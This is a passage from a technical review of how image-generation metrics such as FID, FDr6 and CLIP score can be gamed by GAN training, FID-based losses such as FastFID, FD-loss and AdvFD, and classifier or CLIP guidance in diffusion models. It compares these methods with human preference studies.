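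FD on CLIP features was also lower for Projected GAN (7.55) than for StyleGAN2-ADA (10.3), although people ranked StyleGAN2-ADA's faces higher. A lower FD on features from outside ImageNet therefore didn't guarantee better-looking faces. This seems to conflict with Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' result, but they compared models with similar FIDs, whereas this StyleGAN2-ADA had trained on only 10 million images and had a much higher FID. The two teams also used different CLIP networks.

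Sauer and colleagues say that the study largely agrees with FID, and they call faces a known failure case. They also point out that people can't easily judge diversity from a few samples, and that diversity is Projected GAN's main strength. That explains little of the disagreement on faces, where recall was nearly the same, at 0.464 for Projected GAN and 0.445 for StyleGAN2-ADA. But recall may also be biased, since it too is usually computed on ImageNet classifier features.

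The best evidence for a real gain comes from comparing Projected GAN with the original FastGAN. Both use the same generator design, but Sauer and colleagues doubled the number of channels for Projected GAN. Across all ten datasets, FastGAN won 6 percent of the fidelity comparisons and Projected GAN won 25 percent. On diversity, the figures were 7 and 27 percent. On faces, however, FID fell by 76 percent and FD on CLIP features by 61 percent, while the share of fidelity wins rose only from 2 to 5 percent.

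### A check in image compression

The leak seems to matter less for MS-ILLM, the compression method from *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models*. MS-ILLM stores a photograph as a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the picture, adding plausible fine texture that the code doesn't contain. A discriminator trains the decoder to make this texture realistic.

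The ImageNet classifier VGG influences the discriminator indirectly. The researchers first trained a separate network to assign one of 1,024 labels to each small region of an image, using VGG features to judge how well that network reconstructed pictures. The discriminator then learned to predict these labels for original photographs and to label reconstructed ones as fake. They report that they got no good results when they trained the labeling network without a loss based on pretrained features.

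On CLIC2020, a set of test photographs, MS-ILLM reached the same FID as HiFiC, an earlier GAN-based compressor, with 30 to 40 percent fewer bits. When the researchers switched to SwAV features, MS-ILLM still beat the competing methods at every bitrate, both on CLIC2020 and on a second photo set, DIV2K. Better-matched ImageNet categories therefore probably don't account for the whole gain.

Compression also leaves less room for this kind of leak. The decoder has to rebuild a particular photograph, so it can't lower FID by putting seat belts in more pictures. In the main comparison, MS-ILLM also matched HiFiC on PSNR, a measure of pixel-by-pixel error, so its lower FID didn't come with less accurate pictures. But distances on SwAV features track human judgments relatively poorly, and the MS-ILLM paper cautions that better FID doesn't guarantee that people would prefer its results.

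### Diffusion models trained on DINOv2 features

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that similar interference can occur when developers use ImageNet classifiers to select training images or guide sampling. Recent diffusion models raise a related question because many learn from a pretrained network, often DINOv2. REPA (2024) trains a diffusion model to bring its internal features for a noisy image closer to DINOv2's features for the clean original. REPA-E (2025) extends this to the autoencoder, the network that compresses images before diffusion and restores them afterward. A representation autoencoder, or RAE (2025), compresses images with a frozen network such as DINOv2. The diffusion model generates features like those the frozen network produces, and a decoder turns them into pixels.

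This overlap could inflate the models' scores, but that is an inference from the GAN results, not an established finding. Any effect would be less direct in REPA than in a projected GAN, because REPA's alignment loss uses DINOv2 features of real training images and doesn't compare finished samples with real images. The overlap is greater with an RAE, because the diffusion model learns the distribution of the pretrained features themselves.

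FD on DINOv2 features would be the score most at risk. A generator trained to produce DINOv2 features could do well on it for much the same reason that Projected GAN does well on FID. FID uses a different network, but the generator's FID could still fall if DINOv2's features contain much of the same information about object categories. Averaging over several networks, as FDr6 does, would reduce the effect of any one overlap.

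Researchers could test this by training the same diffusion model with and without alignment, choosing versions with equal FID, and asking people which images look better. If people preferred the unaligned model's images, the aligned model's FID would overstate its image quality, as Projected FastGAN's did.

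## What happens when a generator is trained to minimize FID?

Developers can also put FID directly into the training loss. Generators trained this way using only Inception-v3 features have reached lower FIDs than real photographs, sometimes while moving further from real images by other measures. When the loss used several feature networks, people preferred the resulting images to the original generators' images, but still preferred real photographs.

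For years, FID was impractical as a loss because it needs far more images than a training step handles. Its formula also contains the square root of a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, which is slow to compute and has to be recomputed at every step.

### FastFID

*Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (Mathiasen and Hvilshøj, 2020) sped up the matrix calculation. On their workstation, computing FID with 10,000 generated images took about 20 seconds, half for the features and half for the matrix square root. Using only 128 images cut the feature time to a tenth of a second but didn't shorten the square root calculation, because the covariance matrix is the same size regardless of the number of images.

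Their method, FastFID, relies on the fact that FID needs only the trace of the square root, which equals the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_g\Sigma_r$. Let $C_g$ be a matrix with one column per generated image, holding that image's features minus the average, divided by $\sqrt{m-1}$ for $m$ images. Then $\Sigma_g = C_g C_g^\top$. Two matrix products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so $C_g$ can move from the front of the product to the back:

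$$\mathrm{Tr}\left((\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right) = \sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i\left(C_g^\top \Sigma_r C_g\right)}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ denotes the eigenvalues. With 128 images, the matrix on the right is only 128 by 128. The whole calculation took 0.23 seconds instead of 12.15, which saves almost two weeks over 100,000 training steps. The result is the exact FID of those 128 images, but they are still a very small sample.

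Mathiasen and Hvilshøj added this score to the ordinary GAN loss, scaled so that neither term dominated. They measured FID against validation images, which the loss hadn't used. On CIFAR10's small images, SNGAN, a 2018 GAN, reached an FID of 21.8 when trained normally and 11.5 when trained with the extra loss. The lower score beat the published scores of two newer designs, SAGAN (13.4) and BigGAN (14.7). An older GAN trained on celebrity faces improved from 15.7 to 11.0, and SAGAN on ImageNet improved from 129.5 to 97.6, which is still very poor.

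To test whether the images improved along with FID, researchers trained the generator of a pretrained BigGAN on FID alone, without its discriminator, and tracked how 64 images changed. In every repetition, the generator added ears, eyes or a head to an image of a headless dog. It also added something like a beak to a bird that lacked one.

Some of the dogs ended up with two heads. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj suggest that the FID formula explains why. If one of the 2,048 features responds to heads and the generated set has too few, the mean term rewards the generator for adding heads anywhere. A second head on one dog can make up for a missing head on another. The covariance term rewards features that occur together as they do in real images, such as heads and eyes, which may be why the additions often made sense.

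All 64 images changed visibly, so the generator wasn't just altering a few pixels to fool Inception-v3. However, the researchers updated only the generator's first two layers, to keep training stable. A GAN's early layers mostly control an image's coarse content, so this restriction probably limited the generator's ability to fool Inception-v3 with fine-grained changes.

When Mathiasen and Hvilshøj added FID to the loss of Glow, a generator that has no discriminator, the samples contained unrealistic artifacts. The same happened when they removed SNGAN's discriminator after 1,000 steps and continued training on FID. They hypothesize that the discriminator had been recognizing such artifacts and penalizing the generator for them.

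### Fine-tuning on kernel distances

A kernel distance such as KID, which compares images in pairs, is easier to use as a loss. Aiello, Valsesia and Magli (2023), in *Fast Inference in Denoising Diffusion Models via MMD Finetuning*, used one to help diffusion models produce acceptable images in 5 to 20 denoising steps. Watson and colleagues had earlier used KID to tune the sampling procedure, but Aiello and his coauthors changed the model's weights. They minimized

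$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i, x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the features of generated and real images, $N$ is the batch size, and $k$ measures how similar two feature vectors are. The first term falls when generated images become less alike, and the second when they become more like real ones. Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the generator, this is an unbiased estimate of the squared distance. Batches of 128 images therefore give the right value on average, which isn't true of FID.

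Fine-tuning a generator on Inception features lowered its FID within about 500 updates. On CIFAR10 with five denoising steps, this took ten minutes and lowered FID from 32.7 to 5.48. Fréchet distance on CLIP features fell by the same proportion, about 84 percent. On other datasets, FID fell more than the CLIP distance. For celebrity faces at five steps, FID fell by 86 percent and the CLIP distance by 59 percent. For ImageNet at ten steps, the figures were 40 and 23 percent.

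Aiello and colleagues conclude that the quality gain is real but that some of the improvement in FID lies in the perceptual null space. When they fine-tuned on CLIP features instead, FID for faces was worse (4.65 against 3.04), but they judged the pictures to be sharper. They ran no human study to check this. Their starting point was also unusually bad, since a diffusion model limited to five steps makes obvious errors that almost any reasonable loss would help correct.

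### FD-loss

In April 2026, Yang and colleagues found a way to train on a Fréchet distance estimated from a large sample. Their method, FD-loss, fine-tunes a finished generator. Before training starts, they compute the mean and covariance of the real images' features once, and generate 50,000 images to get initial statistics for the generator. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The generator makes a batch of 1,024 images, and a frozen feature network converts them to features.
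2. The program combines these features with the statistics of earlier batches.
3. It computes the Fréchet distance between the combined statistics and those of the real images.
4. It sends gradients back through the current batch only, treating everything earlier as constant, and updates the generator.
5. It saves the new statistics for the next step.

The statistics can come from a queue that holds, say, the latest 50,000 feature vectors. Alternatively, the program can keep a moving average of the features, $\mu_g$, and of their products, $M_g$:

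$$\mu_g \leftarrow \beta\mu_g + (1-\beta)\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M_g \leftarrow \beta M_g + (1-\beta)M_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \Sigma_g = M_g - \mu_g\mu_g^\top$$

With $\beta = 0.999$, each new batch contributes a thousandth of the total. This version doesn't store any individual features. In both versions, real images influence the generator during fine-tuning only through the loss, which uses the mean and covariance of their features.

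Yang and colleagues tested FD-loss on pMF-B, a small generator that makes ImageNet pictures in a single step and starts with an FID of 3.31. Using statistics from the current batch alone worsened FID to 3.84. A queue of 5,000 features lowered it to 1.05, and a queue of 50,000 lowered it to 0.89. The moving average gave the lowest FID, 0.81.

A queue of 500,000 did less well (1.22), which the researchers attribute to outdated features from earlier versions of the generator. Age can't be the whole explanation, because features in that queue are about 240 batches old on average, compared with about 1,000 batches in the moving average with $\beta = 0.999$. It may also matter that a queue drops old features abruptly.

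Real validation photographs have an FID of 1.68, twice that of the fine-tuned generator. Their FID is above zero because it is measured against the training photographs, which differ slightly from the validation set. FD-loss trains the generator to match the mean and covariance of the training photographs, so its output can match those statistics more closely than a new set of photographs does. A lower FID is therefore little evidence of how real any one picture looks.

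### Why 128 images were enough for FastFID

Batches of 1,024 images were too small for Yang and colleagues, but Mathiasen and Hvilshøj concluded that 128 images were enough for FastFID because FID measured on 10,000 images fell in all three of their GAN experiments. The two results are compatible given the error in a small-batch estimate.

The covariance matrix of 128 images has a rank of at most 127, so the batch has no variation in at least 1,921 of the 2,048 dimensions. Even a perfect generator would therefore get a bad score, and it could lower that score by moving away from the real distribution. If the real features were independent and all had a standard deviation of 1, the expected loss would be lowest when the generated features had a standard deviation of about 0.24 for batches of 128, or about 0.65 for batches of 1,024. Actual Inception features are strongly correlated and vary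 mostly in far fewer dimensions, so the distortion should be smaller, but it still pushes the generator toward too little variety.

A generator that is still far from the real distribution can improve despite this distortion, because most of the gradient reflects genuine errors. SNGAN and SAGAN still had FIDs of 11.5 and 97.6 after training with FID in the loss. The pretrained pMF-B started at 3.31, so it had much less genuine error to correct and the distortion could dominate the gradient. SNGAN also kept its discriminator, which gave it a second training signal that didn't depend on estimating a covariance matrix. No one seems to have tested these explanations separately.

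### FDr6 and the choice of features

FD-loss works with any feature network, which let Yang and colleagues train the same generator on different features and compare the results. Raw Fréchet distances differ by orders of magnitude from one network to another, so they divided each distance by that of real validation images and averaged over six networks:

$$\mathrm{FDr}^6 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{generated}, \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{validation}, \text{training})}$$

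Validation images score 1, and a generator whose images are twice as far from the training images as the validation images are, in every feature space, scores 2. The networks are Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2 (a newer network of the same general type), DINOv2, MAE (trained to fill in missing parts of pictures), and CLIP and SigLIP2 (both trained on captioned images).

The table shows pMF-B after fine-tuning on different features. No version was fine-tuned on CLIP features, so the last column is a held-out metric for all of them.

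| Features in the loss | FID | FDr6 | Ratio on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Among the versions each trained on a single network, the FDr6 ranking nearly reverses the FID ranking. Training on SigLIP features more than doubled FID, to 7.71, but gave the lowest FDr6 of the five. Yang and colleagues say the generators trained on newer networks also produce objects with better structure than the generator with the lowest FID does.

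FDr6 favors the SigLIP version, though, because SigLIP is one of the six networks in the average and the original generator's ratio on it was 31, the highest of the six. Together, SigLIP and CLIP account for two-thirds of the original generator's FDr6, and both learned from captioned images. On the four networks that neither version trained on, the SigLIP version did better than the Inception version on CLIP and DINOv2, but worse on MAE (9.09 against 8.51) and ConvNeXt (2.69 against 1.26). The case for combining SigLIP, Inception and MAE is stronger, because that version beat the original on all three networks it hadn't used.

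FID was more misleading when Yang and colleagues converted JiT, a diffusion model that normally takes 50 steps, into a one-step generator. Without fine-tuning, the medium-sized version produced unusable images in one step, with an FID of 292. FD-loss turned it into a working one-step generator without adversarial training or a teacher model to imitate. For the smallest version, the one-step model trained on Inception features had a much better FID than the original with all 50 steps (0.76 against 3.71), but a clearly worse FDr6 (22.48 against 15.65). Training on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features gave an FID of 1.00 and an FDr6 of 5.53.

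FD-loss doesn't always produce this conflict. For pMF and another one-step generator, iMF, training on Inception features alone lowered FDr6 at every model size.

### A stress test and a vote

Yang and colleagues also tried to break the metrics. They fine-tuned pMF-B to improve Inception-based scores, including the Inception Score, using a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. The Inception Score is high when Inception-v3 classifies each image confidently and the set covers many categories. Real validation images score 232, and the fine-tuned generator scored 660. Its FID also improved, from 3.31 to 2.09. But its images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colors, and FDr6 rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

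The test shows that a generator can get a respectable FID and an outstanding Inception Score while producing plainly bad pictures. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, since nobody would normally train with such a high learning rate. The researchers report repeatedly seeing similar cases in early experiments, with FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1. This led them to look for a measure based on more than one network.

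Since FDr6 might be open to gaming too, they ran a human study. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes. For each vote, a person compared two anonymous grids of nine images from the same ImageNet category and picked the one with higher visual fidelity or called a tie. In some comparisons, the grids came from a generator before and after fine-tuning, with the same starting noise. In others, one grid contained real photographs.

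People preferred the fine-tuned version in all three generator families. They also preferred real photographs to every generator tested, including the largest fine-tuned pMF, which came closest. That generator has an FID of 0.77, less than half that of real validation images, so FID ranks it above the photographs. FDr6 ranks the photographs higher, as the voters did, with a value of 1 for the photographs and 1.89 for the generator.

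All the fine-tuned generators in the study had trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features together, so the votes are good evidence that minimizing a Fréchet distance can improve images, but not that minimizing FID alone does. Yang and colleagues' own impression was that pMF-B looked better after training on Inception features alone, though not necessarily better than other generators with FIDs of 1.0 to 1.5. The study also didn't compare versions trained on different features, so it can't show whether FDr6 ranks them correctly.

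### Fréchet hacking

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) coined the term "Fréchet hacking" for when a generator keeps lowering the Fréchet distance in the feature space used for training while image quality, or the distance in other feature spaces, stagnates or gets worse.

In their simplest demonstration, they froze the generator pMF-B and learned a single noise pattern to add to all of its images, choosing the pattern only to lower FID. It reduced FID by 23 percent, from 3.31 to 2.56, even though it made every image worse by adding visible fine-grained artifacts. By contrast, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had lowered FID by resampling images without changing them.

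The second demonstration trained the smallest JiT model with FD-loss on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, the ratio on Inception features improved by 29.4 percent, while the ratio on CLIP features worsened by 8.5 percent. The main experiments in both papers ran even longer, for about 125,000 steps. Someone using FID to decide when to stop would have kept training while the ratio on CLIP features got worse.

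Using more networks in the loss reduces the problem but may not remove it. The scores in the two papers cover a 50-epoch run and a 100-epoch run of the medium-sized JiT trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE. The average ratio on those three networks fell from 1.43 in the shorter run to 1.02 in the longer one, while on the other three networks it rose from 5.15 to 5.46. That rise is small and comes from only two runs. For pMF-B, the ratio on the other three networks fell as well, from 5.10 in the shorter run to 4.49 in the longer one.

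### An adversarial feature network

Gao and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in using fixed feature networks. Each one ignores some differences between real and generated images, and a generator can keep making errors of that kind at no cost. Their method, AdvFD, adds another network that continues to learn during training. The generator minimizes

$$D_{\text{fixed}} + \lambda D_{\text{adv}}$$

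where $D_{\text{fixed}}$ is the usual FD-loss on SigLIP, Inception and MAE, and $D_{\text{adv}}$ is a Fréchet distance on the features of the additional network. After every second update of the generator, the method updates the additional network to make $D_{\text{adv}}$ larger. In effect, the network searches for features that still differ between real and generated images, and the generator then has to correct those differences. This resembles a GAN, except that a discriminator gives each image a score, while this network supplies features for comparing whole distributions.

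The network could also increase the distance without finding any new difference, just by making its features larger. Multiplying every feature by a constant $c$ multiplies the Fréchet distance by $c^2$. To prevent this, the researchers apply whitening, which rescales the features so that those of real images always have a mean of 0 and a covariance equal to the identity matrix:

$$\bar\psi(x) = \big(\psi(x) - \mu_r\big)\left(\Sigma_r + \epsilon I\right)^{-1/2}$$

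Here $\psi(x)$ is the original row vector of features for image $x$, $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the real images' features, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids division by values near zero. For example, if a single feature has a standard deviation of 10 in both sets and a mean of 50 in real images and 52 in generated ones, the distance is $2^2 = 4$. If the network multiplies the feature by 10, the distance becomes 400. After whitening (and ignoring $\epsilon$), the means differ by 0.2 standard deviations in both cases, so the distance is 0.04.

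Whitening was essential. The table shows results for the smallest JiT model. FDr3 is the average ratio on ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, none of which contributed to the loss.

| Training method | FID | FDr6 | FDr3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| FD-loss, trained for as much time as AdvFD | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| FD-loss plus a PatchGAN discriminator | 0.90 | 5.57 | 8.90 |
| AdvFD with the additional network frozen | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
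| AdvFD without whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

AdvFD lowered FDr3 by 29 percent compared with FD-loss. For the medium-sized JiT the reduction was 41 percent, from 5.46 to 3.20, and for the largest it was 34 percent. The gains on pMF were much smaller. The largest pMF improved from 2.69 to 2.50, perhaps because FD-loss had already brought its images closer to real ones.

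In the control experiments, freezing the additional network removed the gain, so the gain depends on training that network. Training FD-loss for longer didn't help either, but that run isn't an example of Fréchet hacking, because FID, which was part of its loss, also rose. Adding PatchGAN, a discriminator that judges small regions of an image separately, lowered FID slightly but made FDr3 worse, so not every discriminator seems to provide the protection that Mathiasen and Hvilshøj attributed to theirs.

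The additional network starts as a copy of Inception-v3, the same network that the noise pattern had fooled. Gao and colleagues reply that a frozen network stays insensitive to the same differences throughout training, while a learning one can become sensitive to whatever the generator exploits. Starting from SigLIP or MAE gave an FDr3 of about 7.4, worse than the 6.03 from Inception-v3 but still better than FD-loss alone. This comparison slightly favors Inception-v3, because the researchers updated all of its weights but, due to memory limits, only a small set of added weights in the other two.

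FDr3 may not be a fully held-out metric for AdvFD, because Gao and colleagues used it to choose their settings. They tried several starting networks and four values of $\lambda$ on the smallest JiT model, then used the combination with the best FDr3 in their main JiT experiments. Such a small search is unlikely to explain a 41 percent reduction on a larger model. They also report no human study, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Their sample images, all ImageNet pictures at 256 by 256 pixels, have cleaner textures and fewer artifacts, but no independent viewers compared AdvFD's images with those from FD-loss.

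## Why can classifier and CLIP guidance produce adversarial images?

Guidance steers sampling toward images that an image classifier or CLIP scores highly, without changing the generator's weights. Both models respond strongly to certain patterns too faint for people to see, so guidance can raise the score by adding those patterns instead of the requested content. CLIP guidance probably does this to some extent. With classifier guidance, FID improves about as much when the classifier has been trained to resist such patterns, so the patterns probably explain little of the improvement.

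### One step of classifier guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, developed classifier guidance to steer a diffusion model toward a chosen ImageNet class. From a noisy image $x_t$, the diffusion model predicts a bell curve for the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. Guidance shifts the mean:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y \mid x_t),\ \Sigma\big)$$

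Here $p(y \mid x_t)$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$, and $s$ is the guidance scale. One step toward a picture of a corgi works like this:

1. The diffusion model computes $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the current noisy image.
2. The classifier computes the probability that this image shows a corgi.
3. Backpropagation gives the gradient, which tells the program how quickly the logarithm of that probability would rise with each pixel value.
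4. The program multiplies the gradient by $\Sigma$ and $s$, adds the result to $\mu$, and draws the next image from the shifted bell curve.

Suppose one pixel value has a mean of 0.50, a variance of 0.0004 and a gradient of 5. Guidance moves the mean to 0.502 with $s = 1$ and to 0.52 with $s = 10$, a shift of one standard deviation in the second case.

The formula comes from multiplying the diffusion model's bell curve by the classifier's probability raised to the power $s$. If the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6, guidance raises the first image's probability relative to the second by a factor of 1.5 when $s = 1$ and about 58 when $s = 10$. A high scale therefore concentrates the output on images that are easy to classify. When Dhariwal and Nichol guided a model that already used class labels, FID improved from 10.94 to 4.59 at $s = 1$, then worsened to 9.11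 at $s = 10$. Recall, which measures variety, dropped from 0.63 to 0.52 and then 0.32.

### How faint patterns fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an image with a small change, usually too small for people to notice, that makes a network misclassify it. A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose that it takes a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. The weights have an average size of 0.01, and some are positive and others negative. Now raise every pixel value with a positive weight by 0.01, and lower every value with a negative weight by 0.01. All the small effects add up in the same direction:

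$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 15$$

Each value has moved by only 1 percent of its range, so the picture looks almost the same. But if the output is the log-odds of a class, a shift from $-7.5$ to $7.5$ raises the probability from 0.06 percent to 99.94 percent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the output by about 0.04. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so following the gradient produces the harmful pattern immediately.

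Real networks aren't linear, but they can behave almost linearly over small changes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists this as one of several proposed explanations for adversarial examples. Others are that networks rely on features that predict the class but are easy to disturb, and that high-dimensional spaces leave every image close to a class boundary.

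### What the denoiser can correct

Diffusion sampling limits the problem. The denoiser has learned what photographs look like, so it tends to treat a pattern that photographs rarely contain as noise and remove part of it at the next step. Direct pixel optimization has no such correction. But guidance pushes the image again at every step, and Dhariwal and Nichol normally used 250 steps for ImageNet. If a pattern enters near the end, the denoiser has few steps left to remove it.

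Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the guidance scale by a factor of ten without getting adversarial examples. But when they guided a model that hadn't learned class labels at a low scale, $s = 1$, the classifier gave the images a probability of around 50 percent for the chosen class, even though they didn't look like that class to the researchers. At $s = 10$ the probability approached 100 percent and the images looked right. FID did reflect the failure at the low scale. It worsened from 26.2 without guidance to 33.0 at $s = 1$, then improved to 12.0 at $s = 10$.

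Dhariwal and Nichol trained the guiding classifier on noisy ImageNet pictures because it has to classify half-finished images. This makes its predictions more accurate, but guidance depends on its gradients. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or its training loss. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001, but changes its slope by up to 10. This would barely affect a training loss that depends only on the function's values, but a sampler that follows the slope would end up somewhere very different.

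### Does guidance fool the metrics too?

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) raised the suspicion that classifier guidance improves FID and the Inception Score because it is adversarial to classifiers like the one these metrics use. Both metrics rely on Inception-v3, which learned the same ImageNet categories as the guiding classifier, and a pattern that fools one network can fool another. Guidance could therefore produce images that fool Inception-v3 without using its gradients.

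"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" also asks whether classifier-guided diffusion models score well because they start to resemble GANs, which were known to do well on these metrics. A GAN's generator also learns by following a classifier's gradient. Guidance can raise the Inception Score without a hidden pattern, because the score rewards confident classification and guidance favors images that are easy to classify.

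To test these ideas, Ho and Salimans removed the classifier. During training, they hid the class label from the diffusion model for a random share of the images, usually 10 or 20 percent. The model thus learned to predict the noise in an image both with the label $c$ and without it. During sampling, they exaggerated the difference between the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

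If the model predicts noise of 0.5 for a pixel value with the label and 0.3 without it, a guidance strength of $w = 1$ gives 0.7. The table shows the results on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels with 256 denoising steps.

| Guidance strength $w$ | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

Classifier-free guidance reached a best FID of 2.43, better than the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol had reached with a classifier. But it runs the diffusion model twice per step, and with half as many steps its best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than theirs.

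The experiment shows that a sampler can reach such scores without following a classifier's gradient. It doesn't show why classifier guidance improved the scores, because two methods can produce similar curves for different reasons. It also doesn't show that a higher score means better pictures. At $w = 4$ the Inception Score was 421, far above the 232 that Yang and colleagues measured for real validation images in a different setup. Ho and Salimans also noticed that strongly guided images had saturated colors. A sampler can therefore push the Inception Score beyond realistic values without attacking a classifier. Developers who tune $w$ for the lowest FID make that metric a target as well.

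If both noise predictions were exact, their difference would be proportional to the gradient of an implicit classifier that compares how likely the image is with and without the label. Ho and Salimans correctly reply that real networks make imperfect predictions, so the difference isn't generally the gradient of any classifier. However, its direction could still be close to that of such a gradient.

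A textbook, *Generative Models* (2026), gives a better reason to expect fewer hidden patterns with a diffusion model. A classifier can ignore most of an image and still get the label right, but a diffusion model has to account for the whole image, so its predictions depend on much more than the features that identify the class.

### A classifier with better gradients

Kawar and colleagues kept the classifier but used adversarial training, in which a program attacks each training image and the classifier learns to label the attacked version correctly. Their version first adds noise to an ImageNet picture, because the classifier will have to guide noisy images. The attack then follows the classifier's gradient only until the classifier makes a mistake, because a full attack on a very noisy image would have been too difficult for the classifier early in training.

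The linear example suggests why this improves the gradients. An attacker who can change every pixel value by 0.01 can shift the output by 0.01 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A classifier can reduce that shift by giving up thousands of small weights that help only slightly and keeping larger ones on features that separate the classes well. People are more likely to recognize those features.

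Changing a picture to raise an ordinary classifier's probability for "dog" usually adds what looks like faint noise. With an adversarially trained classifier, the change tends to add something doglike, such as fur or a snout. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients. Classifiers without adversarial training also acquire it to some degree when their output is averaged over many noisy copies of the image.

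Kawar and colleagues compared both kinds of classifier on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with the same diffusion model.

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

This is better evidence about Ho and Salimans' suspicion than classifier-free guidance was. If the ordinary classifier had lowered FID mainly by adding adversarial patterns, a classifier that resists them should have lost much of the gain, but FID improved slightly. However, both classifiers learned ImageNet categories, so guidance may still lower FID by matching those categories better, as in Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' resampling experiment.

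Human raters also compared pairs of images made with the same class and starting noise, and clearly preferred those guided by the adversarially trained classifier. FID had fallen by only 4 percent, so it barely reflected an improvement that people could see. Some of that preference may have come from trading away variety, since recall also dropped.

### CLIP guidance in GLIDE

CLIP guidance replaces the class with a written prompt. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, used it with a text-to-image diffusion model of 3.5 billion parameters. The update is the same as before, except that the gradient now belongs to the similarity between CLIP's embedding of the image, $f(x_t)$, and its embedding of the caption, $g(c)$:

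$$\hat\mu = \mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

In classifier-free guidance, the model predicts noise both with the caption and with an empty text. On COCO captions, this method offered a better or nearly equal trade-off between FID and Inception Score, and between precision and recall, compared with CLIP guidance. But CLIP guidance could reach a much higher CLIP score at a given FID.

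Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model that computed the score. OpenAI's public CLIP computed the score, while guidance used a larger CLIP model that the researchers had trained on noisy images. The scoring model was technically held out, but both models were trained by the same method on overlapping data and could easily have shared errors.

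To check, the researchers showed people two images at a time and asked which looked more photorealistic or which better matched a caption. They collected 1,000 comparisons for each question. People had already chosen the best guidance scale for each method in an earlier round, so a badly chosen scale didn't put CLIP guidance at a disadvantage. The researchers reported the results as Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess, where only the differences between scores matter.

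| Guidance | Match to caption | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| None | −106.2 | −88.6 |

By the Elo formula, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance about 71 percent of the time on photorealism and 62 percent of the time on matching the caption. The caption result is stronger evidence against the CLIP score, because the score is supposed to measure how well an image matches its caption.

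By the same formula, CLIP-guided images have a 69 percent chance of beating unguided images on matching the caption, but only a 52 percent chance on photorealism. CLIP's gradient thus carried real information about the prompt, but following it also raised the score in ways that didn't help people recognize the content.

The human study fits Nichol and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it. Nobody isolated an adversarial pattern in the images, and CLIP can also give an image a high score for a visible shortcut, such as a written word in place of the object it names.

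### Noisy training images and altered copies

Early CLIP guidance used public CLIP models, which had been trained on clean images. Programs that used them to guide diffusion models needed extra losses and image alterations to produce anything recognizable. Nichol and colleagues thought the main reason was that CLIP had not been trained on noisy, half-finished images. They trained a smaller CLIP model on noisy images and used it to guide an ImageNet diffusion model toward written prompts. They judged the results to be as good as or better than those from a popular program that used all the extra losses and alterations.

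Noise-aware CLIP makes guidance simpler, but it evidently doesn't remove the gap between CLIP's score and human judgment. The main GLIDE comparison used a noise-aware CLIP model, and people still preferred classifier-free guidance.

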